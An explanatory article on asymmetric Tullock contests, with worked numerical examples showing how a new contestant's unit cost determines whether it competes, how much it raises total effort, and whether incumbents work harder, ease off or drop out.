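# How an entrant's strength determines its effect on total contest effort

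## Contests between unequal rivals

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend money, time or work to win a prize, and the losers do not get back what they spent. In a race for a drug patent, for example, several companies pay for laboratories, staff and trials, but only one gets the patent. Each company can raise its chance of winning by doing more research, but this lowers its rivals' combined chance by the same amount.

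When a new rival joins a contest, its effort adds to the total, but the existing rivals may respond by working harder, easing off or giving up. Their response depends a good deal on how strong the newcomer is. This applies today to artificial intelligence, where a leak of a leading laboratory's technology may allow new developers to join the race without becoming the leaders' equals.

*An Introduction to Contests* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024) describes patent races, elections, lawsuits, wars, lobbying and sport as having the same structure. Contestants take costly actions to win a prize, and a rule called the contest success function turns those actions into chances of winning. Corchón's survey, *The theory of contests*, completes the description with a cost function, which gives each contestant's cost for each level of action.

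The effort people put into a contest can be wasteful or useful to society, depending on the setting. In 1967 Gordon Tullock, the American economist after whom the standard contest model is named, argued that the usual estimates of the harm done by monopolies left out what firms spend on becoming monopolies, including bribes, campaigns for favourable laws and litigation. Beviá and Corchón note that Alexander Graham Bell faced 600 lawsuits over his telephone patent. Anne Krueger, writing about import tariffs in 1974, called such spending rent-seeking, and it is mostly waste from society's point of view. Research effort, however, may itself produce something useful. Corchón concludes that a planner who cares about social welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might subsidise a research contest.

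Even where effort is welcome, total effort may be the wrong measure. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, point out that the organiser of a research contest may care most about the winner's effort. Whether a larger total is good or bad therefore depends on what the effort does.

### Tullock's model

The model dates from Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2008), which disputed a common assumption at the time that rivals for a prize will together spend its entire value. Tullock thought the reality was much more complicated, because the average cost of competing may differ from the cost of competing a little harder.

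*The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) describes the game Tullock proposed, in which two players bid for a political favour. The higher bidder is more likely to win but not certain to, because the politician may consider things other than the bids or may be able to tell the bids apart only roughly. Each player's chance of winning is their bid raised to some power r, divided by the sum of all players' bids raised to that power. A contest with this rule, for any number of players, is a Tullock contest.

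The exponent r measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead in effort raises a player's chance of winning. At r = 1 the game is a lottery contest, the case economists have studied most. It works like a raffle, in which a player who holds 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30 per cent chance of winning. As r grows without limit, the game becomes an all-pay auction, in which the player who exerts the most effort is certain to win and no one recovers their effort.

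In a lottery contest among n identical rivals, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize. Two rivals each spend a quarter of the prize, or half in total, while five together spend four fifths. Adding another identical rival reduces what each one spends but always raises the total, which approaches the value of the whole prize as the field grows.

Other parts of the theory took longer to settle. Lockard and Tullock later edited *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, a collection of papers on the puzzles that the 1980 essay had raised, and subtitled it "Chronicle of an Intellectual Quagmire". They wrote that they believed in a logical solution "even if we do not know what it is".

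One reason to use this formula is that it can be derived. Stergios Skaperdas proved in 1996 that a short list of requirements leads only to Tullock's rule, and later economists derived it, for some values of r, from explicit models of innovation tournaments and patent races. Corchón, who reports both results, accepts most of the requirements but finds the one that matters most for entry debatable. It implies that a third contestant leaves the relative odds of the other two unchanged if their efforts stay the same. For example, if A was twice as likely to win as B before C arrived, A is still twice as likely afterwards.

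His counterexample is a three-team football league. Team 1 always takes more points than Team 2 from their two matches, so it would always win a league of just those two. Team 3 then joins. It always loses both matches to Team 2, and it is equally likely to win both or lose both against Team 1. When Team 3 beats Team 1, Team 2 wins the league. Team 3 never wins the league, but its entry cuts Team 1's chance of winning from certainty to one half. A research race could break the rule in a similar way if a newcomer followed the same line of work as one incumbent and so hurt that incumbent more than the others. The Tullock contest rules this out by assuming that, at given efforts, an entrant reduces every existing contestant's chance of winning in the same proportion.

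### Rivals who differ

Tullock dealt with unequal players only briefly in 1980, as Baye and colleagues mention, and for some time most work on them concerned two contestants. Two are too few for the present question because neither ever drops out, whereas in a larger field a weak contestant may do best to make no effort. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*, solved the lottery contest for any number of rivals who differ in how much they value the prize or in their ability to win it.

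Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, found a way round the main technical obstacle. The usual method looks for a list of efforts, one per contestant, in which each is the best reply to all the others, and with many unequal contestants the algebra gets messy. They worked with a single number, the total, and asked what share of any given total each contestant would want to supply. The contest is in equilibrium at the total where those shares add up to one. In the lottery contest with constant unit costs there is exactly one such total, so the model gives one definite prediction for any set of contestants. (This is not so in general. If doubling one's spending more than doubles one's effect on the outcome, there may be several equilibria or none.)

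The model needs little notation. Let V be the value of the prize. Let y be the amount that one contestant produces of whatever counts toward winning, which in a research race is research progress, and let Y be the sum of these amounts over all contestants. Let c be what the contestant pays for each unit of y. Its expected payoff in the lottery contest is then

payoff = V × (y / Y) − c × y

The fraction y/Y is the contestant's share, written s, and is also its chance of winning. The first term is therefore the prize times the chance of winning it, and the second is the cost of the contestant's effort, which it bears whether it wins or loses. The formula assumes that contestants are risk-neutral, so a 50 per cent chance of 100 is worth 50 to them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each contestant, in which no contestant could gain by changing only its own choice.

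### Effective effort and spending

The payoff formula contains two quantities that could be called effort. The first is effective effort, y, which alone determines the chances of winning. The second is spending, c × y, which is needed to work out what the contest costs. Two laboratories may each spend ten million dollars on the same problem, but the one with better tools may get twice as far and so have a better chance of winning.

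Authors use "effort" for either what a contestant spends or the effective amount that spending produces. Cornes and Hartley use it for spending, call the effective amount "input", and note that measuring how much of the prize the rivals use up requires adding their spending, not their input. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise use "effort" for any expenditure of resources and "impact" for its effect on the contest. But *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) uses "total effort" for total effective effort, the sum of the amounts that set the winning chances, in a model where some contestants must spend more than others to produce the same amount.

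The contestants in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) differ only in how much they value the reward. A unit of effort costs each of them the same, so total effort and its total cost rise and fall together. When unit costs differ, a new competitor can raise one total without raising the other, so readers comparing papers have to check which total each one uses.

### What makes a contestant strong

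A contestant can be strong because it pays less for its resources, gets more out of each unit of resources, or values the prize more. A drug company, for example, might rent laboratory space cheaply, have a better method for screening compounds, or already own a sales network that would make a patent worth more to it than to a rival.

For predicting effective effort, a contestant's costs, productivity and valuation of the prize can be combined into one number, the ratio of its unit cost to the value it puts on the prize. If a unit of resources costs k and yields a units of effective effort, the unit cost is c = k/a, so halving the price of resources has the same effect as doubling what they yield. Corchón accounts for the value of the prize, V, by dividing the contestant's payoff by it. This changes the scale of the payoff but not the choice that maximises it, and leaves the contestant's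 share minus (c/V) × y, where y is its effective effort. A contestant with a unit cost of 2 that values the prize at 200 will therefore choose the same effective effort as one with a unit cost of 1 that values it at 100. The same ratio governs the decision to compete at all in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), which allows both costs and values to vary across any number of players.

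The equivalence does not extend to spending. In the pair just described, the first contestant spends twice as much as the second for the same effective effort. In Corchón's formulas for two contestants, one who is twice as productive as an otherwise identical rival wins two times in three, and both spend the same amount. A contestant who instead values the prize twice as highly also wins two times in three, but spends twice as much as its rival. It is simplest to give every contestant the same prize value and represent all differences in strength by unit cost, with a lower unit cost meaning a stronger contestant.

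### Three incumbents and a newcomer

In a small example, three incumbents, A, B and C, compete in a lottery contest for a prize worth 100. Their unit costs are 1, 1.25 and 1.75. A is the strongest, B is not far behind, and C must spend 75 per cent more than A to make the same progress.

Suppose, purely to show how the accounts work, that A produces 20 units of effective effort and B and C produce 10 each.

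| Contestant | Unit cost | Effective effort | Chance of winning | Spending | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| B | 1.25 | 10 | 25% | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| C | 1.75 | 10 | 25% | 17.50 | 7.50 |
| Total | | 40 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

Total effective effort is 40 and total spending is 50. B and C have the same chance of winning, but C spends 5 more.

The efforts in the table are not an equilibrium, because B would do better to produce more. One more unit would cost B another 1.25 but raise its chance of winning from 10 in 40 to 11 in 41, which adds about 1.83 to its expected prize. That gain comes from A, whose expected prize would fall by about 1.22, and C, whose expected prize would fall by about 0.61. Both would then have reason to reconsider their own efforts.

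A fourth contestant, D, now considers joining. D could be a near-peer of A, with a unit cost close to 1. It could be a mid-tier entrant, with a unit cost that leaves it clearly behind the leaders but still able to compete. Or it could be a laggard, with a unit cost so high that competing is barely worthwhile or not worthwhile at all. In each case, the questions are whether D competes, whether its entry raises or lowers total effective effort and total spending, and whether A, B and C each work harder, ease off or stop.

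## When an entrant raises total effective effort, and by how much

D's decision depends on how its unit cost compares with the total effective effort it would face. Working out what D's entry changes requires first finding the equilibrium among A, B and C.

### The share function

Take a contestant with unit cost c in a lottery contest for a prize worth V. One more unit of effective effort costs it c and raises its chance of winning, but the rise is smaller the larger its share already is. Someone who holds half the tickets in a raffle and buys another one dilutes their own tickets along with everybody else's. With the rivals' efforts held fixed, the gain from a small extra amount of effort, per unit, is

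V × (1 − s) / Y

where s is the contestant's share and Y the total. This is the derivative of V × (y / Y) with respect to y. A contestant that makes any effort does best at the point where this gain equals c. Setting the two equal and solving for s gives

s = 1 − cY/V

When this is negative, the contestant does best by making no effort, so its share is zero. Cornes and Hartley call this rule the share function. It falls in a straight line from just below one, when the total is tiny, to zero at Y = V/c, and stays at zero for larger totals. A stronger contestant's line is flatter and reaches zero at a larger total.

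Cornes and Hartley describe the reasoning behind it as replacement. A contestant's effort fits a given total if, when that effort is removed from the total, the contestant would choose to put back exactly the same amount. The German game theorist Reinhard Selten had already used this idea in 1970 under the name *Einpassungsfunktion*, or fitting-in function.

With V = 100 and unit costs of 1, 1.25 and 1.75, the three incumbents have the following shares at three possible totals.

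| Total effective effort | A's share | B's share | C's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 140% |
| 50 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 60 | 40% | 25% | 0% | 65% |

A total of 40 is not an equilibrium, because at that level the three contestants want to supply 140 per cent of it. At 60 they want to supply only 65 per cent. Their shares add up to one only at 50. This equilibrium is unique because each contestant's share falls as the total rises, until it reaches zero and stays there. The sum of the shares therefore starts near three, falls until it reaches zero, and passes through one exactly once.

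### The equilibrium total and the participation cutoff

Suppose m contestants are active. Adding up their share functions and setting the sum equal to one gives m − Y × (sum of their unit costs)/V = 1, and so

Y = (m − 1) × V / (sum of the active contestants' unit costs)

The incumbents' unit costs add up to 4, so Y = 2 × 100 / 4 = 50, as in the table. Multiplying each share by this total gives individual efforts of 25 for A, 18.75 for B and 6.25 for C.

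The same total equals (m − 1)/m × V, divided by the average unit cost. If every unit cost is 1, this is the familiar (n − 1)/n of the prize. This form seems to allow an entrant to lower the total. One more contestant raises (m − 1)/m, but a weak one also raises the average cost, and if it is weak enough, the second effect is larger.

Such an entrant never competes. A contestant that has produced nothing has a share of zero, so its first unit of effort is worth V/Y to it. If its unit cost is V/Y or more, even that first unit is not worth producing. V/Y is therefore the participation cutoff, which is 100/50 = 2 for a newcomer facing A, B and C.

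Substituting the formula for Y shows that the cutoff equals the sum of the active contestants' unit costs divided by m − 1. The prize has dropped out. If the prize doubled to 200, the total would double to 100 and the cutoff would still be 2, because the incumbents' extra effort would exactly cancel the attraction of the bigger prize to a weak outsider. (This assumes that the prize is worth the same to everyone and that entry itself costs nothing.)

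Whether a newcomer is strong enough to compete depends partly on how many rivals it has and how strong they are. Against two identical rivals with a unit cost of 1, a newcomer can compete if its unit cost is below 2. Against three it needs to be below 1.5, and against ten it needs to be below about 1.11. The rivals' strength has a similar effect. A newcomer with a unit cost of 2.5 would not enter a contest with A, B and C, but if A were absent, the cutoff would be 3. The newcomer would then enter, have a 9 per cent chance of winning and raise the total from 33.3 to 36.4.

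### What one entrant adds

Suppose D enters with a unit cost below the cutoff. At the old total of 50, the incumbents' shares already add up to one, so D's positive share brings the sum above one, and 50 is no longer an equilibrium. Since the sum falls as the total rises, the new equilibrium must have a higher total. The total rises however the incumbents respond, even if one of them gives up.

A stronger D seeks a larger share at every total at which it competes, which raises the equilibrium total further. If D is at or beyond the cutoff, it seeks no share at a total of 50, so the shares still sum to one and the total stays at 50.

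The same result follows from the formula. Let S be the sum of the incumbents' unit costs and m the number of incumbents. If D is active and no incumbent drops out, the total changes from (m − 1)V/S to mV/(S + c). The second is larger exactly when c is below S/(m − 1), which is the participation cutoff. Any entrant that would lower the total according to the formula therefore stays out.

| D's unit cost | Active contestants | Total effective effort | Change | D's chance of winning | Cutoff afterwards |
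|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | A, B, C | 50 | | | 2 |
| 2.5 | A, B, C | 50 | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| 1.9 | A, B, C, D | 50.8 | +0.8 | 3.4% | 1.97 |
| 1.5 | A, B, C, D | 54.5 | +4.5 | 18.2% | 1.83 |
| 1 | A, B, D | 61.5 | +11.5 | 38.5% | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | A, B, D | 72.7 | +22.7 | 63.6% | 1.38 |

The mid-tier entrant, whose unit cost is 1.5, raises total effective effort by well under half as much as the near-peer, whose unit cost is 1. An entrant just inside the cutoff hardly changes the total. Lowering D's unit cost from 2.5 to 2 adds nothing, lowering it to 1.5 adds 4.5, lowering it to 1 adds another 7.0, and lowering it to 0.5 adds another 11.2.

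As long as no incumbent drops out, the rise in total effective effort equals the share D would want at the old total, times V, divided by the new sum of unit costs. With a unit cost of 1.5, D would want a quarter of the old total, so the rise is 0.25 × 100 / 5.5, or about 4.5. D itself produces 9.9 units, but the incumbents together cut back by 5.4.

The total also has to stay below 100, however strong D is. A contestant is active only when the total is below V/c, which is 100 for A, the second-strongest contestant when D is the strongest. If the total reached 100, D would have no active rival and no reason to make more than a token effort. A unit cost of 0.1 for D gives a total of 90.9, and 0.01 gives 99.0, with A as D's only active rival in both cases.

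### Checking who is still active

The formula for Y is correct only if m counts just the contestants who exert effort, and an entrant can change who they are. Suppose D, with a unit cost of 1, joins the three incumbents and all four are counted. The unit costs then sum to 5, and the formula gives a total of 3 × 100 / 5 = 60. At that total, A and D would each have a share of 40 per cent and B would have 25 per cent. Those shares add up to 105 per cent, which leaves C with an impossible share of minus 5 per cent.

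Negative effort is impossible, so C has to come out of the calculation. For A, B and D, the unit costs sum to 3.25 and the total is 2 × 100 / 3.25, or 61.5. Their shares are 38.5, 38.5 and 23.1 per cent. The cutoff is 1.63, which is below C's unit cost of 1.75, so C exerts no effort. Leaving C in would have understated the new total by 1.5 and the effect of D's entry by more than a tenth.

One pass is not always enough, because removing a contestant who should not be there raises the calculated total and lowers the cutoff, so another who looked active before may now fail the test. The safe procedure is to drop everyone with a zero or negative share, recalculate, and repeat until all the remaining shares are positive.

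### Related results for the lottery contest

An active entrant lowers every incumbent's chance of winning, because that chance is 1 − cY/V and entry raises Y. Matros (2006) proved this in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* for contestants who value the prize differently. In that model, adding a player also increases rent dissipation, the extent to which rivals use up the prize in fighting over it, but an individual's spending may rise or fall.

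The table, read from bottom to top, shows what happens when an organiser removes a contestant. Removing a contestant can never raise total effort in the lottery contest, but it can in the all-pay auction. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries found in 1993 that an organiser of an all-pay auction may get more effort by excluding the contestant who values the prize most, a result called the "exclusion principle". Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, solved the lottery contest for any number of lobbyists with unequal valuations and showed that the principle does not apply there.

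In both papers, every contestant has the same cost of effort. When unit costs differ, as in the running example, entry may even lower total spending.

### The general theorem

The argument so far relies on constant unit costs. In real contests, each further unit of progress may cost more than the one before, or contestants may differ in both the level of their costs and how those costs rise. Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, proved that entry raises total effective effort in a much wider class of contests. *Aggregate comparative statics* (Acemoglu and Jensen, 2013), which covers contests, markets and public goods, provided the basis for that work.

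In Jensen's model each contestant chooses an input x, such as hours of work. One function, h(x), turns the input into effective effort, and another, C(x), gives its cost. Both may differ from one contestant to the next. Apart from smoothness, the theorem has these conditions:

- More input always means more effective effort and more cost, and no input means no effective effort.
- If nobody else were competing, each contestant would find it worthwhile to make at least some effort.
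- At every level of input, h″/h′ is no greater than C″/C′, where one dash marks a function's slope and two dashes mark the rate at which the slope changes.

The last condition matters most. Acemoglu and Jensen describe it informally as the cost function being "more convex" than the function that produces chances of winning. The marginal cost of effective effort is C′/h′, and the condition holds exactly when this never falls as the contestant produces more. Constant marginal cost just satisfies it. Neither function needs to be convex or concave on its own. Acemoglu and Jensen give the example of a contestant whose effective effort grows exponentially with input, which looks like strongly increasing returns to scale, but whose costs grow exponentially at least as fast.

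Jensen showed that under these conditions the contest has exactly one equilibrium, and an entrant increases total effort. In Acemoglu and Jensen's version, the increase is strict whenever the entrant is active. Jensen also showed that the total rises if any contestant's marginal cost falls at every level of effort, so replacing a weak entrant with a stronger one cannot lower the total.

The participation cutoff also applies in this more general setting. Cornes and Hartley found that, when the marginal cost of effective effort is constant or rising, a contestant's decision to compete depends only on the cost of its first unit. A contestant whose marginal cost starts low and then climbs steeply will therefore enter even against a strong field, though it may never produce much effort. If its marginal cost starts at almost zero, it never drops out.

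### Why the proof needs neither substitutes nor complements

Economists often work out how a game responds to a change by using a consistent pattern in how players react to each other. In a game of strategic complements, each player wants to do more when the others do more, so an initial change reinforces itself. In a game of strategic substitutes, each player wants to do less when the others do more.

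In the lottery contest, A's best reply rises and then falls as its rivals' total effort grows. If the rivals produce 9 units between them, A's best reply is 21 units. If they produce 25, it is 25. If they produce 64, A cuts back to 16 because further effort would be a poor investment, and at 100 A makes no effort.

Gama and Rietzke (2017), in *Robust Comparative Statics in Contests*, explain why no choice of formula would avoid this. In a two-player contest that one player must win, the players' chances of winning add up to one. So if extra effort by player 2 makes player 1's next unit of effort more effective at raising player 1's chance of winning, extra effort by player 1 must make player 2's next unit less effective by the same amount. The two players therefore cannot both treat effort as a complement, or both treat it as a substitute.

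Acemoglu and Jensen proved that in games with strategic substitutes, an entrant reduces the combined action of the existing players. They point out that even in these games, the total including the entrant need not rise. The known examples of this come from markets in which firms choose how much to produce. The result about contests therefore needs its own proof.

The proof relies on a contestant's payoff depending only on its own action and on the total. For any assumed total, the condition on costs guarantees that each contestant has at most one effort level that is a best response consistent with that total. The sum of these efforts exceeds the assumed total when that total is very small and falls short of it when it is very large. In equilibrium, the two are equal. An entrant adds zero or more to the sum at every assumed total, so the equilibrium total rises or at least does not fall.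 A's effort may rise and then fall as the assumed total increases, but this does not affect the argument.

Acemoglu and Jensen's earlier theorem assumes that payoffs change smoothly everywhere, but in the lottery contest they jump at zero. If nobody makes any effort, each contestant is assumed to have an equal chance of winning, but the slightest effort by one of them would make it certain to win. Jensen dealt with this by showing that no equilibrium lies near zero, because at very small totals the contestants together always want to supply more than that total. In the example, each of the three shares would be close to 100 per cent at such totals, so they could not add up to 100 per cent. It is then enough to consider totals above some small positive level, where payoffs change smoothly and the earlier theorem applies.

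### Races that nobody may win

A patent race can end with no patent. The standard way to model this is to add a constant R to the denominator, so that a contestant's chance of winning becomes y/(R + Y) and the chance that nobody wins is R/(R + Y). This approach goes back to the economist Glenn Loury's 1979 model of identical firms. Jensen compares R to a casino that holds raffle tickets but does not react to what the players do.

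The theorem covers this case too. Entry raises total effective effort, and so does a fall in R. The second condition in the list above now has some bite, since a contestant facing only the house must still find a little effort worthwhile. (When R is zero it holds automatically.)

Suppose the house holds R = 5 in the running example. Each active contestant's chance of winning is 1 − c(R + Y)/V, and these chances and the house's must sum to one. A, B and C then produce a total of 47.4, compared with 50 without the house, and the race fails 9.5 per cent of the time. If D joins with a unit cost of 1.5, the total rises to 51.2 and the chance of failure drops to 8.9 per cent. The improvement is small, partly because the race was already likely to succeed.

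This probability may be what matters to someone who wants the invention and does not mind who makes it. Gama and Rietzke note that the chance of at least one success depends only on the total of effective effort, which they call force, and not on how much input was used to produce it.

They also show where the theorem stops. Their contestants are identical, but the cost of further effective effort is allowed to fall as a contestant produces more, which breaks Jensen's third condition. If it falls only mildly, the total still rises with the number of contestants, so Jensen's condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. If it falls steeply and R is above zero, entry can lower the total. In their numerical example, with a prize of 10 and R = 3, the equilibria in which all contestants behave alike have these totals:

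| Number of contestants | Total effective effort | Chance that anyone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 17.1% |
| 2 | 0.414 | 12.1% |
| 3 | 0.357 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 0.332 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.319 | 9.6% |

Gama and Rietzke compare this to a natural monopoly, such as a water network, where one large supplier is cheaper than several small ones. A sole contestant grows large enough to reach the low costs that come with scale, whereas five contestants each stay small and pay the high costs of starting out. Research might work this way if it needs an expensive laboratory before the first result but produces later results cheaply.

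But the example has other equilibria. In one, a single contestant produces 0.618 and all the others do nothing, no matter how many there are, so a newcomer that stays inactive leaves the total unchanged. With returns to scale this strong, the entrant's costs are not enough to predict its effect, because the outcome also depends on which contestants expect the others to stay out.

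## How incumbents respond: more effort, less effort or exit

In a lottery contest with constant unit costs, an entrant affects an incumbent only by changing total effort. It makes no difference to the incumbent whether one strong entrant or several weak ones raised the total. If the total stays the same, as the economist Simon Anderson and co-authors found for markets with free entry, incumbents have no reason to change their own effort.

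An incumbent's effective effort is its share multiplied by the total, so the share function gives

y = Y × (1 − cY/V)

for any total below V/c, and zero beyond that. Plotted against the total, this effort rises to a peak and then falls.

The slope of this curve is 1 − 2cY/V. Since cY/V equals 1 − s, the slope can be written in terms of the incumbent's share alone:

change in effort for each unit added to the total = 2s − 1

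When total effort rises slightly, an incumbent with a 60 per cent share adds 0.2 units of effort for each extra unit of the total. An incumbent with a 50 per cent share does not change its effort. One with a 20 per cent share cuts its effort by 0.6 units, and one with a share near zero cuts it by nearly a whole unit.

### Why a contestant with more than half defends its lead

If you hold 60 of the 100 tickets in a raffle, one more ticket would raise your chance of winning by 0.396 percentage points. If the other players buy 10 more tickets first, your next ticket would raise it by 0.410 points, so buying becomes slightly more attractive. If you hold only 30 of the 100, your next ticket would raise your chance by 0.693 points before the others buy their 10 and by 0.655 points afterwards, so buying becomes less attractive.

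When other players buy more tickets, this has two opposite effects on the value of another ticket to you. Each ticket is a smaller part of the total, so another one is worth less. But your share has also fallen, so more of another ticket's value comes from the other players and less from the tickets you already hold. The second effect is larger if you hold more than half the tickets.

A contestant therefore exerts the most effort, V/(4c), when it contributes half of total effort. With a prize of 100, this maximum is 25 units for A, 20 for B and 14.3 for C.

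Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, distinguished between the favourite and the underdog in a contest between two unequal players. For contests with more players, Jensen calls a contestant an "absolute favorite" if it is at least as likely to win as everyone else combined. If the race may end without a winner, "everyone else" includes the house, which wins when no contestant does. Under the conditions of Jensen's theorem, an absolute favourite raises its effort when another contestant enters or an existing rival becomes stronger. Every other incumbent is "cowed", in Jensen's word, and cuts its effort, even if it is more likely to win than any single rival. This is why an added player could raise or lower an individual's spending in the model Matros studied.

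A small entrant can make an incumbent work harder only if that incumbent supplies more than half of total effort, so at most one incumbent can respond this way. Of two unequal incumbents, the stronger always supplies more than half. In a larger field, the leader needs a big cost advantage to do so. Against two identical rivals, their unit cost must be over 1.5 times the leader's, and against nine, over 1.89 times. If every rival's unit cost is more than twice the leader's, the leader supplies more than half regardless of the number of rivals.

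### Contests with other rules

*Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) examines how far this pattern extends beyond Tullock's formula. In its model, a contestant's performance depends on both effort and luck, more effort makes a good performance more likely, and the best performance wins. The lottery contest is a special case in which each unit of effort adds one random draw, as when a drug company tests one more compound, and the best draw wins.

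The main condition is that a little more effort helps mainly those already working hard when the task is hard, and mainly those who are not when it is easy. Kirkegaard proved that under this condition, the favourite in a two-player contest works harder when its rival does, while the underdog works less. If each contestant can also, with enough effort, match any performance its rival is capable of, both work hardest when their chances of winning are even.

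The result is weaker when luck affects the contestants differently. For example, if one product developer's results vary more than another's, a contestant's effort may peak when its chance of winning is not one half. Kirkegaard also describes a borderline family of two-player contests in which each player's best level of effort does not depend on the other's.

Less is known about larger fields outside the lottery contest. Kirkegaard showed that in any pair of contestants with the same kind of technology, the one less likely to win has less reason to work when the other works harder. The one more likely to win may respond to the other's extra effort by working more or less, but is more likely to work less the harder the rest of the field is working.

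Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, question whether Tullock's formula should be trusted on this point. In every two-player Tullock contest, extra effort by the player who is ahead makes the other player's next unit of effort less effective. They call this effect suppression, and because it comes from the shape of the formula, changing r cannot remove it.

They argue that suppression suits a patent race in which the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. If rivals can learn from the leader by imitation, reverse engineering or hiring its staff, the leader's extra research may make theirs more productive. They call this empowerment and build a different contest formula that allows for it. Extra effort by the trailing player then makes the leader's next unit of effort less effective, so the leader's incentives also reverse. The prediction that weaker incumbents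 reduce their effort is therefore least reliable in research races where knowledge spreads easily.

### Entrants of ordinary size

The 2s − 1 rule applies to a very small rise in total effort. But a real entrant may raise the total by a quarter or a half, and the incumbent's share falls as the total rises.

In the lottery contest, the slope of the effort curve falls at a constant rate as the total rises. Its average between the old total and the new one is therefore halfway between the slopes at the two ends. Let s₀ be the incumbent's share before entry and s₁ its share afterwards. The average of 2s₀ − 1 and 2s₁ − 1 is s₀ + s₁ − 1, so for an incumbent that stays in the contest

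change in effort = rise in the total × (s₀ + s₁ − 1)

An incumbent's effort rises if the two shares sum to more than one, stays the same if they sum to one, and falls if they sum to less.

For example, in a contest with a prize of 100 and two incumbents whose unit costs are 1 and 1.5, total effort is 40. The leader contributes 24 of this, a share of 0.6, which makes it an absolute favourite. The table shows how the leader responds to entrants of different strengths.

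| Entrant's unit cost | Total effective effort | Leader's share | Leader's shares before and after, summed | Leader's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 40 | 0.600 | | 24 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 0.556 | 1.156 | 24.7 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 0.500 | 1.100 | 25 |
| 1 | 57.1 | 0.429 | 1.029 | 24.5 |
| 0.833 | 60 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 60.6 | 0.394 | 0.994 | 23.9 |

An entrant with the same unit cost as the leader raises the leader's effort to 24.5, but a stronger entrant, with a unit cost of 0.8, lowers it to 23.9. The leader's effort first rises and then falls as competition increases, and the stronger entrant increases competition enough to bring the leader's effort below its level before entry.

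Jensen's theorem lists entry among the changes that make an absolute favourite work harder, but the proof of this part uses the slope of the contestant's effort at an equilibrium, so the result is local, meaning that it covers only small changes. It therefore does not establish that the leader's effort rises in every row, even though a literal reading implies this. Acemoglu and Jensen explicitly state that their own result for individual efforts is local. They also require every contestant's effort to lie strictly between its lower and upper limits, which rules out an incumbent whose effort drops to zero.

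In the lottery contest, two parts of the result hold for active entrants of any size. An incumbent that contributed half of total effort or less before entry cuts its effort, because entry reduces its share further. An incumbent that still contributes at least half of total effort after entry has raised its effort.

A leader whose share falls from above half to below it exerts more effort than before if total effort has grown by a factor smaller than the leader's original odds of winning, s₀/(1 − s₀). A leader that started with a 60 per cent share had odds of 1.5 to 1, so it works harder as long as total effort has grown by less than half. With an initial share of 80 per cent, the odds are 4 to 1, and total effort would have to quadruple before the leader's effort fell back to its original level.

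### What A, B and C do

In the running example, A makes exactly half the total effort before D arrives, and B and C each make less. All three therefore cut their effort as long as D is active, however strong D is.

| Contestant | Effort with no entrant | Effort if D's unit cost is 1.5 | Effort if D's unit cost is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 24.8 | 23.7 |
| B | 18.75 | 17.4 | 14.2 |
| C | 6.25 | 2.5 | 0 |
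| D | | 9.9 | 23.7 |
| Total | 50 | 54.5 | 61.5 |

(The figures are rounded, so the columns may not add up exactly.)

A hardly reacts to the mid-tier entrant because A starts at the peak of its effort curve, where the curve is flat. A's effort falls by less than 1 per cent, while B's falls by 7 per cent and C's by 60 per cent. When the near-peer enters, A's effort falls by about 5 per cent and B's by about 24 per cent, and C stops competing altogether.

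Entry lowers A's expected payoff even though A's effort stays steady. In this model, an active contestant's expected payoff, net of effort, is V × s². A's payoff falls from 25 to 20.7 when the mid-tier entrant joins, and to 14.8 when the near-peer joins.

### When C gives up

C's unit cost is 1.75, so it makes no effort once the total reaches 100/1.75, or 57.1. With all four contestants active, the total is 300/(4 + c), where c is D's unit cost. This reaches 57.1 when c is 1.25. D therefore displaces C if its unit cost is 1.25 or less. (It is a coincidence that B's unit cost is also 1.25.)

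The same steps give a general rule. Suppose there are m active incumbents, and the weakest of them has a unit cost of k. An entrant displaces that incumbent if the entrant's unit cost is no more than

(m − 1) × k − (sum of the other incumbents' unit costs)

For C, this is 2 × 1.75 − 2.25, which is 1.25 again. The size of the prize does not matter. With only two incumbents, the rule reduces to the three-player rule in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*. If all three players value the prize equally, the weakest drops out when its unit cost is at least the sum of the other two players' unit costs. In the two-incumbent contest above, the incumbent with a unit cost of 1.5 would therefore leave if the entrant's unit cost were 0.5 or less.

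In this model, C's effort shrinks smoothly to zero as D's unit cost falls towards 1.25, so total effort does not jump when C leaves. If D were slightly weaker, C would stay in the contest but exert hardly any effort.

B is harder to displace than C. Once C has left, B leaves only if D's unit cost is 0.25 or less. A stays in however strong D is, because total effort never reaches 100, the level at which A would leave.

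These thresholds assume that all players choose their effort at the same time. An entrant that can commit first, for example by building a laboratory that its rivals can see, may behave differently. Dixit found that a player will commit to more effort than in the simultaneous contest if none of its rivals is an odds-on favourite. The 2s − 1 rule suggests that this is because rivals who each have less than half the total respond to extra effort by cutting back, which benefits the player who committed.

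If the mid-tier entrant, with a unit cost of 1.5, moves at the same time as the others, it produces 9.9 units and has an expected payoff of 3.3. If it moves first, its best choice is 16.3 units, which brings the total to exactly 57.1 and drives C out. Its expected payoff rises to 4.1. An entrant too weak to drive C out in a simultaneous contest may therefore choose to do so when it can commit first.

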